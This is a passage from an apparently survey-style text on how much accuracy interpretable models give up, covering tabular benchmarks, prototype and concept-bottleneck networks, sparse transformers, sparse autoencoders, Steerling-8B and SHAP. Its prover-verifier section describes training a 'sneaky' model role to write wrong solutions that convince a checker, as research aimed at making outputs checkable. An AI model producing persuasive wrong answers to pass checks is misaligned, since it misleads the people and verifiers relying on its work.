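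The EBM with pairs is more accurate than the neural network and closes 91% of the gap between the linear model and XGBoost, though XGBoost's error is still 18% lower. On four of the other five data sets, which cover house prices, survival on the *Titanic*, income and diabetes, the EBM with pairs did at least as well as both black boxes. XGBoost did best on the fifth, which covers wine quality. But Koike ran XGBoost and the EBM at their default settings, and analysts who care about accuracy usually tune a model first.

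### Evidence that the gap is small

Hoadley's credit scorecard, which narrowly beat a neural network, points the same way, but one data set says little about tables in general.

Researchers have since measured the "cost of comprehensibility" on 90 yes-or-no prediction tasks from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated tables. Their readable models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions with at most seven elements, such as seven rules or seven coefficients. They chose seven because psychologists have estimated that short-term memory holds about that many items. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer and support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. The researchers also counted trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements as black boxes.

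The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 tasks. The difference was small on most tasks, but the black box won by a very large margin on a few, and the readable model won by a wide margin on a few others, so the average gap doesn't reliably predict the gap on any one task.

The same researchers also trained readable models on the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. These surrogate models were slightly more accurate on average than readable models trained on the outcomes themselves. The gain came from the tasks where a black box was more accurate than the readable models. One possible reason is that the black box had filtered out some of the noise in the labels.

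The comparison could have used stronger models on both sides. Its limit of seven elements rules out most scorecards, and it included no GAM among the readable models and no boosted trees among the black boxes. The researchers also picked the best model of each type by its score on the test data, which favors the side with more candidates, in this case the black boxes.

Kruschel and colleagues systematically compared models, with a focus on GAMs. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the comparison as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, though on a narrow set of data sets. Kruschel and colleagues also found that the EBM was among the modern GAMs that best combine performance and interpretability.

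Billa and colleagues tested many more types of readable model, nine for predicting quantities and seven for predicting classes, on 216 real data sets. The methods included EBMs, optimised sparse trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Including tuning, the project took more than 700,000 training runs.

When the task was to predict a quantity, the methods had a clear ranking, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top, and the characteristics of a data set helped to predict which method would do well. Classification tasks produced no stable ranking, and the same characteristics were not useful for choosing a method, so an analyst has to try several readable models. Trying several takes computing time, because the methods that search for the sparsest model took significantly longer to train than simple baselines. Billa and colleagues call this extra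 time an "interpretability tax".

They did not include black boxes, so their results do not measure the accuracy gap. The results do suggest that many studies have measured it against the wrong readable model. A study whose only readable model is a linear model or an ordinary decision tree for predicting quantities will tend to overstate the gap.

### Evidence that a gap remains

Careful tuning changes how models compare in accuracy. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tiny tables, images converted into tables and tasks unsuited to a random split into training and test data. They then ran 16 kinds of model, trying up to 201 settings for each and combining the results of different settings into an ensemble.

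TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model's expected share of wins against another is

1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400)).

The tuned and ensembled EBM scored 1292. The leader, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569. The 277-point difference implies that RealMLP has the lower error in about 83% of comparisons.

That sounds decisive, but a win rate contains no information about the margin. A model whose AUC is 0.001 higher on every table wins every comparison, and so does one whose AUC is 0.1 higher. Erickson and colleagues therefore also report *improvability*, the percentage by which the best model's error on a table is lower than the error of the model in question:

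improvability = (model's error − best error) / model's error × 100%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Average improvability over the 51 tables was 6.4% for RealMLP, 14.4% for the EBM and 30.6% for the linear model, all tuned and ensembled.

Suppose each model has exactly its average improvability on a table, and the EBM has an AUC of 0.80. The best model's error (1 − AUC) is then 0.171, RealMLP's AUC is about 0.817, and the linear model's is about 0.753. Moving from the linear model to the EBM gains nearly three times as much AUC as moving from the EBM to RealMLP.

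Breiman's A+ for random forests' predictions also looks dated beside these results. In TabArena, the EBM is rated 91 points above the tuned and ensembled random forest and should beat it on about 63% of tables, though their average improvability is almost the same (14.4% for the EBM and 14.9% for the forest). So a GA2M is now about as accurate as the black box that did most to popularise the trade-off, but newer black boxes are more accurate than both.

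An EBM is also not slow to train compared with the strongest competing models. The median training time for the full tuning procedure was 1,332 seconds per thousand rows for the EBM and 6,565 seconds for RealMLP on the same type of processor. For the linear model it was 47 seconds.

### The newest black boxes

Since 2025, the leading black boxes for tables have been *tabular foundation models*, neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. A bank can give such a model its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application. The model then predicts the new loan's outcome without further training on the bank's data.

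*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists all 99 entries in the TabArena rankings as of October 2026. The table shows some of them. Its first two entries are foundation models at their default settings, and its last three are tuned and ensembled.

| Model | Elo | Improvability, all 51 tables | Classes (38 tables) | Quantities (13 tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
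| LimiX-2 | 1948 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| RealMLP | 1476 | 15.1% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| EBM | 1254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The EBM's improvability has risen from 14.4% to 20.6%, mainly because the best error on many tables has fallen. The EBM trails Kumo-Tabular by 703 points, which implies that it loses about 98% of their comparisons. If both models had their average improvability on a hypothetical table and the EBM had an AUC of 0.80, Kumo-Tabular would have an AUC of about 0.83. In 2025, the same calculation gave RealMLP an AUC of 0.817. The accuracy gap on tables therefore seems to have grown, though it is much smaller than the win rate suggests.

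The two measures also diverge when tasks that predict classes are separated from tasks that predict quantities. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 1,245 points on quantities and by 618 on classes, yet the EBM's improvability is lower on quantities, at 16.4% against 22.1%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark measures error differently for the two kinds of task, but it shows that a model can lose more often without losing by a wider margin.

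These rankings also apply only to data that analysts can split at random. A bank trains its model on past loans to predict future ones, and the economy may change in between. Cheng and colleagues report results from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes tables split by time or by group, but nobody has tested an EBM on it, so we don't know whether the foundation models would keep their lead over EBMs on such tables.

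### Does a GA2M count as interpretable?

All of these gaps are calculated on the assumption that the EBM is readable. Koike disputes this for GA2Ms as analysts commonly use them. In the bike-rental comparison, the EBM had 13 inputs and was allowed five times as many pair effects, so its plots could include up to 65 contour maps, out of 78 possible pairs, as well as 13 curves. Many of the plots from such models also have sharp local jumps that are hard to check against what an expert knows. Koike found this even in a much smaller EBM for survival on the *Titanic*, where the curves for age and fare had no clear trend. Koike's evidence is the plots themselves, and tests with users are needed to find out whether people can use such models.

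TabArena's best EBM is even harder to read because it averages many EBMs. When the target is a quantity, an analyst can average the curves of several GA2Ms to get a single GA2M, but the result includes every pair that any member uses. When the target is a class, the average may not be a GA2M if the ensemble averages probabilities, because the contributions add up only on the log-odds scale. The EBM at its default settings scored 1202 in the 2025 rankings, with an improvability of 16.0%, and tuning and ensembling reduced its improvability by only 1.6 percentage points.

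Koike's proposal, the bivariate additive model (BAM), is a GA2M with much simpler parts. Each part is a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs, described by its centre, height, tilt and widths. Training chooses the pair of inputs for each part. A BAM that predicts survival on the *Titanic* has only three parts. The first raises the chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the three parts add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a baseline of −0.010. The total is −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

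On the bike data, a BAM with 15 parts had an error of 66.0. The size of the accuracy gap there depends on where the reader draws the line:

| Most complex model accepted as readable | Error | Gap to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 101.3 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 59.2 |
| BAM with 15 parts | 66.0 | 25.4 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 8.8 |

A reader who rejects the EBM with pairs as too complicated thus faces a gap nearly three times as large. On the *Titanic* data, however, the simpler BAM did slightly better than the EBM with pairs, with an AUC of 0.869 against 0.865, a difference well within the variation between test samples. On house prices it did worse than even the EBM without pairs. Adding parts generally improved the BAM's accuracy, so users can choose how many plots they are willing to inspect for better accuracy.

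Another approach starts from the black box and makes part of it visible. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last layer of a foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. Their method, KernelICL, predicts

ŷ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + ... + w_n y_n,

where y₁ to y_n are the outcomes of the training cases and the weights add up to 1. A case gets more weight the closer it lies to the new case in the model's internal representation. In one version, only the *k* nearest cases count, and they count equally. If *k* is 20 and 14 of the 20 most similar past borrowers defaulted, the bank's estimate for a new applicant is 70%.

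The loan officer can look up those 20 borrowers and judge whether they resemble the applicant. This account of the final step is exact, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which estimates what the model did. But the foundation model determines which borrowers are similar by turning each record into 512 numbers with no plain meaning, so the officer cannot tell why one borrower is near and another far away. Miftachov and colleagues measure how easily a user can inspect a prediction using *perplexity*, roughly the number of past cases that share the weight. A lower perplexity means fewer records to check, but it does not measure how understandable the similarity is.

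On 55 data sets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models. Making the last step visible therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that interpretability requires little loss of accuracy, since most of the model remains a black box. A bank that must tell an applicant which facts led to a refusal would still need another method.

### Noisy outcomes and strong interactions

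Averages over 51 tables hide large differences between tasks. The table below gives TabArena's 2025 results for eight of these tasks, with the linear model and the EBM both tuned and ensembled. The last column shows the share of the EBM's error that the best single model removes.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best single model | EBM error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious loan delinquency | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% |
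| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Accepting a coupon in a car | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 64% |
| Healthcare expenses | Error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,499 | 0% |
| Diamond prices | Error | 1,144 | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 | 44% |

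On the three credit tasks, the EBM comes within 0.004 of the best AUC. These results support Hoadley's view of credit scoring, and the models compared with the EBM are much stronger than his colleague's neural network. Accuracy depends more on which readable model is chosen than on whether the model is readable. For credit-card default, a bank that compared only logistic regression with a black box would find a gap of 0.043, but with an EBM the gap is 0.004.

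The airline row shows that a high improvability can correspond to a small absolute gain. The best model removes 64% of the EBM's error, but the EBM's AUC is already 0.986, so the gain is only 0.009. Whether that matters depends on the use. If the bank must find a few frauds among millions of payments, a small gain at an AUC this high may save a great deal of checking.

Credit outcomes are noisy, so the argument about label noise predicts small gaps. On some small, noisy tables, even a linear model does about as well as the best single model. In predicting whether past blood donors will give again, the linear model's AUC was 0.755 and the best single model's was 0.756. In the comparison on 90 tasks, researchers used a simple regression to relate the gap to standard measurements of each data set. The gap tended to be smaller where the data contained more noise or irrelevant information, and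 larger where no straight boundary could separate the classes. Noise hurt both kinds of model, but it hurt the black boxes more. With only 90 observations, the regression supports the noise argument but doesn't prove it.

Noise alone does not guarantee a small gap. The best AUC is 0.852 for coupon acceptance and 0.867 for loan delinquency, so cases are about equally hard to rank in the two tasks, even for the best models. Yet the EBM trails by 0.045 on coupon acceptance and by 0.002 on loan delinquency. As in the earlier worked example, the gap depends on how often the readable model disagrees with the best one as well as on the noise.

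Foundation models may also be less reliable on noisy tables than their rankings suggest. Cheng and colleagues discard synthetic training tables whose outcome is too hard to predict. They acknowledge that many real tables resemble the discarded ones, and that their model may therefore do worse on data with a weak signal.

Strong interactions can widen the gap, depending on how many inputs act together. Pair effects are enough for much of the bike data. On healthcare expenses, the EBM had the lowest error of any single model, 26% below the linear model's. On the wing-section data, the best model almost halves the EBM's error. These data are physical measurements with only five inputs, which leaves less room for noise. The gap is plausibly due to interactions among three or more inputs, which pair effects cannot express.

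As an extreme example, suppose a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its three switches are on, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing the positions of any two switches still leaves the chance of failure at 50%. A GA2M trained on these data would therefore give every case a 50% risk, because it only adds up the effects of single switches and pairs. A decision tree with eight end points would be right every time and easy to read.

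A black box that is much more accurate than an EBM is therefore not always much more accurate than other readable models. On the bike data, a single decision tree had an error of 58.6, far below the 99.8 of the EBM without pairs, though trees at default settings often grow too large to read. TabArena's 2025 comparison included no short optimised trees, rule lists or symbolic regression. Since Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of readable models for classification, some of the gaps in TabArena's results might shrink if analysts tried several readable models on each table.

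## How large is the gap for images and language?

Each column in a table of loans records a fact that someone considered useful. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly every number changes while the bird stays the same. A GAM with one curve per pixel would be nearly useless, because no level of brightness at a single pixel makes it much more likely that the photograph shows a sparrow.

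Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call images, sound and text "raw" data. The individual inputs mean little alone, so a network has to combine them into useful features, such as an edge, a wing bar or a beak. These learned features make the network accurate, but people cannot interpret them. The labels also often contain little noise, so noise does little to narrow the gap. Birdwatchers, for example, mostly agree on what a clear photograph shows.

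Interpretability also means something different here. An interpretable model for tabular data usually uses few inputs, but Rudin and colleagues ask whether using only a few pixels would make an image classifier interpretable to anyone. They recommend networks whose intermediate steps a person can inspect.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. The original version is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photographs of 200 bird species. It works as follows:

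1. A convolutional network, the standard black box for images at the time, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region.
2. The model stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a copy of one cell from a training photograph, so an analyst can display the patch it came from.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest cell in the new photograph. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
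4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 and the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The final sum is exact, as in a GAM, so a user can see how much each comparison contributed.

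Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, with penalties that draw each image towards a prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. In the second, it replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. This allows the prototypes to be displayed but could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how far the correct species' score can fall if the prototypes move only a short distance. In the third stage, the algorithm refits the weights used in step 4.

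Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was comparable in accuracy to the same kind of network without prototypes, for both birds and car models. Several prototype networks combined were about as accurate as some of the best deep networks of the time. But each network has its own prototypes, so a combination of three would have 6,000 for the birds. The bird photographs had also been cropped to the bird, which makes the task easier than it would be in the field.

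A prototype shows which patch of the new image resembles which old patch, but not how they are alike. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) addresses this by showing several patches for each prototype instead of one. In one case, a single patch suggested that the model was matching a bird's red feet, while the larger set indicated that it was matching a grey wing and a white belly. As with KernelICL on tables, an opaque network still determines what counts as similar.

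### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues proposed a different design in 2020, the concept bottleneck model, which attaches names to the intermediate features:

1. People label each training image with concepts, such as "grey wing" or "hooked beak", as well as with the species.
2. A network learns to estimate a score for each concept from the image.
3. A second model predicts the species from the concept scores alone. If this model is linear, each species' total is a weighted sum of named concepts.

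A user can read the scores and weights, and can correct a wrong concept score to see whether the prediction changes. The labels in step 1 are expensive, and the list of concepts may be incomplete. If two species differ only in a feature missing from the list, a strict bottleneck cannot tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason.

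Rudin and colleagues take a more favorable view, citing prototype networks and concept bottlenecks among many computer-vision techniques "that do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability", even on the hardest benchmarks.

One reason for caution about that claim is *concept leakage*, in which a concept score carries information that its name does not mention. Suppose habitat would help to identify a species but is not on the list of concepts. The network might learn to give hooked beaks a score of 0.91 when they are photographed at sea and 0.94 when they are photographed in a forest. The second model can use this difference to recover accuracy, although no named concept refers to habitat. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The label is incomplete even though the variable's calculated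 contribution to the output is correct.

Even when a concept bottleneck model matches a black box, the accuracy gap may not be zero, because some of the model's accuracy may come from information hidden in its concept scores. A rough check is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy drops.

Some later designs recover the accuracy by adding a second, unlabelled channel beside the concepts and training the model to keep concept-related information out of it. Users then know that part of each prediction does not come from named concepts, and the designer has to decide how large that part may be.

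Chen's claims date from 2018 and those of Rudin and colleagues from 2021, and ProtoPNet was compared with convolutional networks of that period. These sources suggest that the accuracy gap with those networks is small, but they do not show how far a prototype or concept model would trail the strongest image models of 2026.

### Inferring ratings from reviews

Single words carry more meaning than single pixels. "Terrible" in a product review is evidence of a low rating wherever it appears, though "not terrible" is a problem for any model that only counts words. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, measured how well word counts predict ratings. They took 10,000 Amazon reviews from each of four product categories, split equally among the five star ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

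The most readable model was VADER, a fixed list of words and rules for scoring sentiment. Logistic regression and naive Bayes were also tested, and both give each word its own weight when the inputs are word counts. A support vector machine and a small neural network were harder to read. The largest black box was BERT, a language model that other developers had trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to product reviews. Some combined systems used BERT's predicted rating as an extra input to one of the other models.

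| Category | VADER | Best of logistic regression and naive Bayes | BERT | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 28.8% | 48.1% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Office products | 31.9% | 54.3% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Automotive | 27.9% | 49.9% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Video games | 24.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

The accuracy gap is 4 to 6 percentage points. As with tables, the choice of readable model matters far more, since the learned word weights score about 20 points or more higher than VADER in every category.

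Complexity alone gained little. When Atrey and colleagues gave logistic regression and the small neural network the same word frequencies, with rare words given more weight, the network was ahead by at most 1.4 points and was 1.8 points behind on automotive products. BERT's advantage probably owes much to the text it had already learned from. Training logistic regression on more of the Amazon database's 82.8 million reviews might have narrowed the gap, and using a newer language model than BERT might have widened it.

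Star ratings are also noisy labels, unlike the species of a bird. *Seeing stars*, a 2005 paper on film reviews, lists the reasons: one reviewer's high praise reads like another's lukewarm approval, reviewers are inconsistent, and the text does not always support the rating. The models mostly confuse neighbouring ratings, which is consistent with noisy labels. In this respect, predicting review ratings is more like predicting loan defaults than identifying birds, so we would expect a modest gap if the noise argument is right.

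Atrey and colleagues concluded that accuracy generally rises as interpretability falls, with many exceptions. This conclusion depends partly on their interpretability score, which combines the opinions of 20 experts with the number of parameters. BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the small neural network has 67,845, so on their scale the parameter count separates BERT from the other models but barely distinguishes those models from each other. They add the scores of the models in a combined system, so a logistic regression that takes BERT's rating as one input counts as less interpretable than BERT. The accuracy figures do not depend on these scoring choices.

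### Transformers with few connections

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The usual measure of its error is the *loss*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. No model that a person could read in full predicts tokens nearly as well as large networks do, so researchers have tried to make parts of a large network understandable and measured how much this worsens its predictions.

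Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose internal units are connected by large grids of weights. Normally almost every weight is in use, and each unit is used for many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each grid, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

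They then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened the text. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while the model still performed well, fixing each removed unit at its average value. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text.

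Gao and colleagues understood one of the circuits well enough to predict its mistakes. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability had the same weakness.

Sparse models are more legible than ordinary models of comparable ability, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* found that the loss of ordinary left-to-right models falls in proportion to C^(−0.060), where C is the computation spent on training. At that rate, a method that needs 100 times the computation would have a loss 32% higher on the same budget, and one that needs 1,000 times would have a loss 51% higher. These estimates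 are rough, because the rate comes from different data and other model sizes.

When Gao and colleagues made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. However, the team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt such networks will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even if they do, interpreting the result will take work, since each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day of a researcher's time.

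A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary transformers. This is further evidence that sparse models are readable, but it does not reduce the compute they need.

### Replacing activations with a dictionary

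Another approach starts from a finished model. The numbers that a network computes on the way to its output are its *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + a_n d_n, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero.

Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states, and many other things. If the model continues to run on its original activations, it loses no accuracy, and the dictionary is a post-hoc explanation. The model loses accuracy when it runs on the readable reconstruction instead of h, because the reconstruction lacks whatever the dictionary missed.

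OpenAI measured this gap on GPT-4 in 2024, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When the researchers replaced the original activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. By the same rough conversion as before, a tenfold cut in computation raises the loss by about 15%. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, but larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so the gap does not shrink merely because the model grows.

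It is also uncertain how much understanding the dictionary provides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites evidence that training from different random starts produces different features, and that partly random dictionaries do as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits built from such features had thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections.

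### Steerling-8B

Instead of looking for features afterwards, the company Guide Labs builds them into training. It released an eight-billion-parameter language model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), in February and described the method in full in August. The model is a concept bottleneck for text:

1. An automatic system labels more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts, such as sarcasm or Mediterranean cuisine.
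2. A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers h at each position. A *concept module* then splits h into a part made of known concepts, a part made of unknown concepts that the model has learned without labels, and a residual.
3. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token splits exactly into the contributions of the same three parts.

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position. A user can push the output towards or away from a concept by adding or removing its direction. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, training the model to respond to such changes had almost no effect on its benchmark scores.

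The residual is a compromise between legibility and accuracy. Guide Labs tried leaving it out, which would have sent every prediction through the concepts, but the model's capability dropped enough that they kept it. After final training, the concept module supplies 89% of the total magnitude of the contributions. That figure includes the unknown concepts, which have no human label and are three times as numerous as the known ones, so the known concepts account for less than 89%. Guide Labs also used a language model to rate how well each known concept's typical tokens match its name, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

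To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, one without the module and one with it, over a thousandfold range of computation. In ordinary left-to-right models, each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 13% without the module and about 15% with it. In *diffusion* models, which, like Steerling, fill in masked tokens in any order within a block, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Guide Labs says the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

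On these figures, the penalty shrinks as models grow, at least over the range tested. One reason is that the list of concepts stays the same size, so the module's share of all parameters falls from 89% in a model with ten million parameters to 4% in Steerling and less than 1% in the largest models. But the smallest models exaggerate the trend because the module makes up so much of them, as Guide Labs acknowledges. The fitted lines also imply that models with the module would eventually overtake ordinary ones, which is a reason not to extrapolate far from them.

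Guide Labs did not train an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model on the same data, so the loss of accuracy at full size has to be judged against other developers' models. According to Guide Labs, these all used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as its own. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

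| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's score is 11% below the average of the other six, close to the roughly 10% that Guide Labs gives. The instruction-trained model's score is 26% below the average of the other five instruction-trained models.

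LLaDA 8B is the closest match to Steerling because it is also a diffusion model and is the same size. Its base version scores 10 points higher on average, but the gap varies by test. LLaDA scores 70.3 on grade-school mathematics and Steerling scores 44.4, while the two are level on common-sense sentence completion and Steerling leads by 6 points on hard science questions. Guide Labs attributes the weakness in mathematics to training data with little mathematics or code, and some of the lost knowledge to a schedule that masked too much of the text. These ordinary engineering mistakes would have hurt a black box too, so the comparison cannot establish how much of the 10-point gap is due to interpretability.

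Steerling is also only partly interpretable, because its concept module comes after the transformer, which does most of the computing and remains opaque. Guide Labs says that it guarantees answers to certain questions about an output and does not claim that people can understand the entire model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) argues that text models with a single layer of concepts near the output reveal little about how evidence builds up across the earlier layers. Its own method exposes learned concepts at several layers.

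### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A user who wants to know whether an answer is right may not need to understand the network. A written solution that somebody can check may be enough. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property *legibility* and distinguish it from explainability. A legible solution need not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

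Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct. The remedy was a game in repeated rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
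2. The large model, the *prover*, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The next round trains a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so the old tricks stop working.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the accuracy was much higher. But it was still lower than that of the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

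The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier but not the prover, so we can't tell from their results whether the tax shrinks as provers improve.

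Kim and Lee's remedy divides the work between two models. A *solver* is trained only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% for the translated solutions, and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way, to be both correct and convincing.

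Almost no accuracy is lost now, but the user has to train and run a second model. If the translator always kept the solver's answer and were rewarded only for being convincing, it would also make wrong answers look plausible. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the reward when the solver is wrong, so that a more convincing output lowers the translator's reward.

The accuracy figures make their evidence look stronger than it is. They report that the text became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. They used only one solver, with seven billion parameters, so the effect of scale is unknown here too. They also note that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its low score. If so, the tax that the translator removed was smaller than the 35-point gap between the two methods.

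## What does it cost to add explanations to a complex model?

A bank that keeps its black box and explains its decisions afterwards loses no accuracy. But it has to compute the explanations, keep them up to date and check them. People who receive them may also learn things the bank wanted to keep private. An interpretable model can be slow to train, but the bank does that work once per model, whereas it has to produce a post-hoc explanation for each decision it explains.

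### The Shapley value

The feature attribution method SHAP borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. For a model with M inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ].

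The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. If the inputs become known one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that the inputs in S, and no others, come before *i*. The share is therefore the average change in output when *i* becomes known.

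Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that only this formula gives additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gaps from *background data*, a sample of other cases. Suppose a bank's model uses late payments, savings and loan size. To estimate the risk when only late payments are known, SHAP keeps the applicant's late payments, copies the savings and loan size of each of 100 other applicants in turn, and averages the 100 outputs. Three inputs give eight combinations, with these invented results:

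| Inputs that keep the applicant's own values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Late payments | 19% |
| Savings | 13% |
| Loan size | 10% |
| Late payments and savings | 25% |
| Late payments and loan size | 22% |
| Savings and loan size | 16% |
| All three | 31% |

Late payments add 9 points when nothing else is known, 12 when savings are known, 12 when loan size is known and 15 when both are. The formula gives these four cases weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the share of late payments is

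9/3 + 12/6 + 12/6 + 15/3 = 12 points.

The same calculation gives 6 points for savings and 3 for loan size. The three inputs' contributions total 21 points, the difference between this applicant's 31% and the average of 10%. Loan size adds nothing by itself but adds 6 points once the other two inputs are known, so the formula has to consider every combination.

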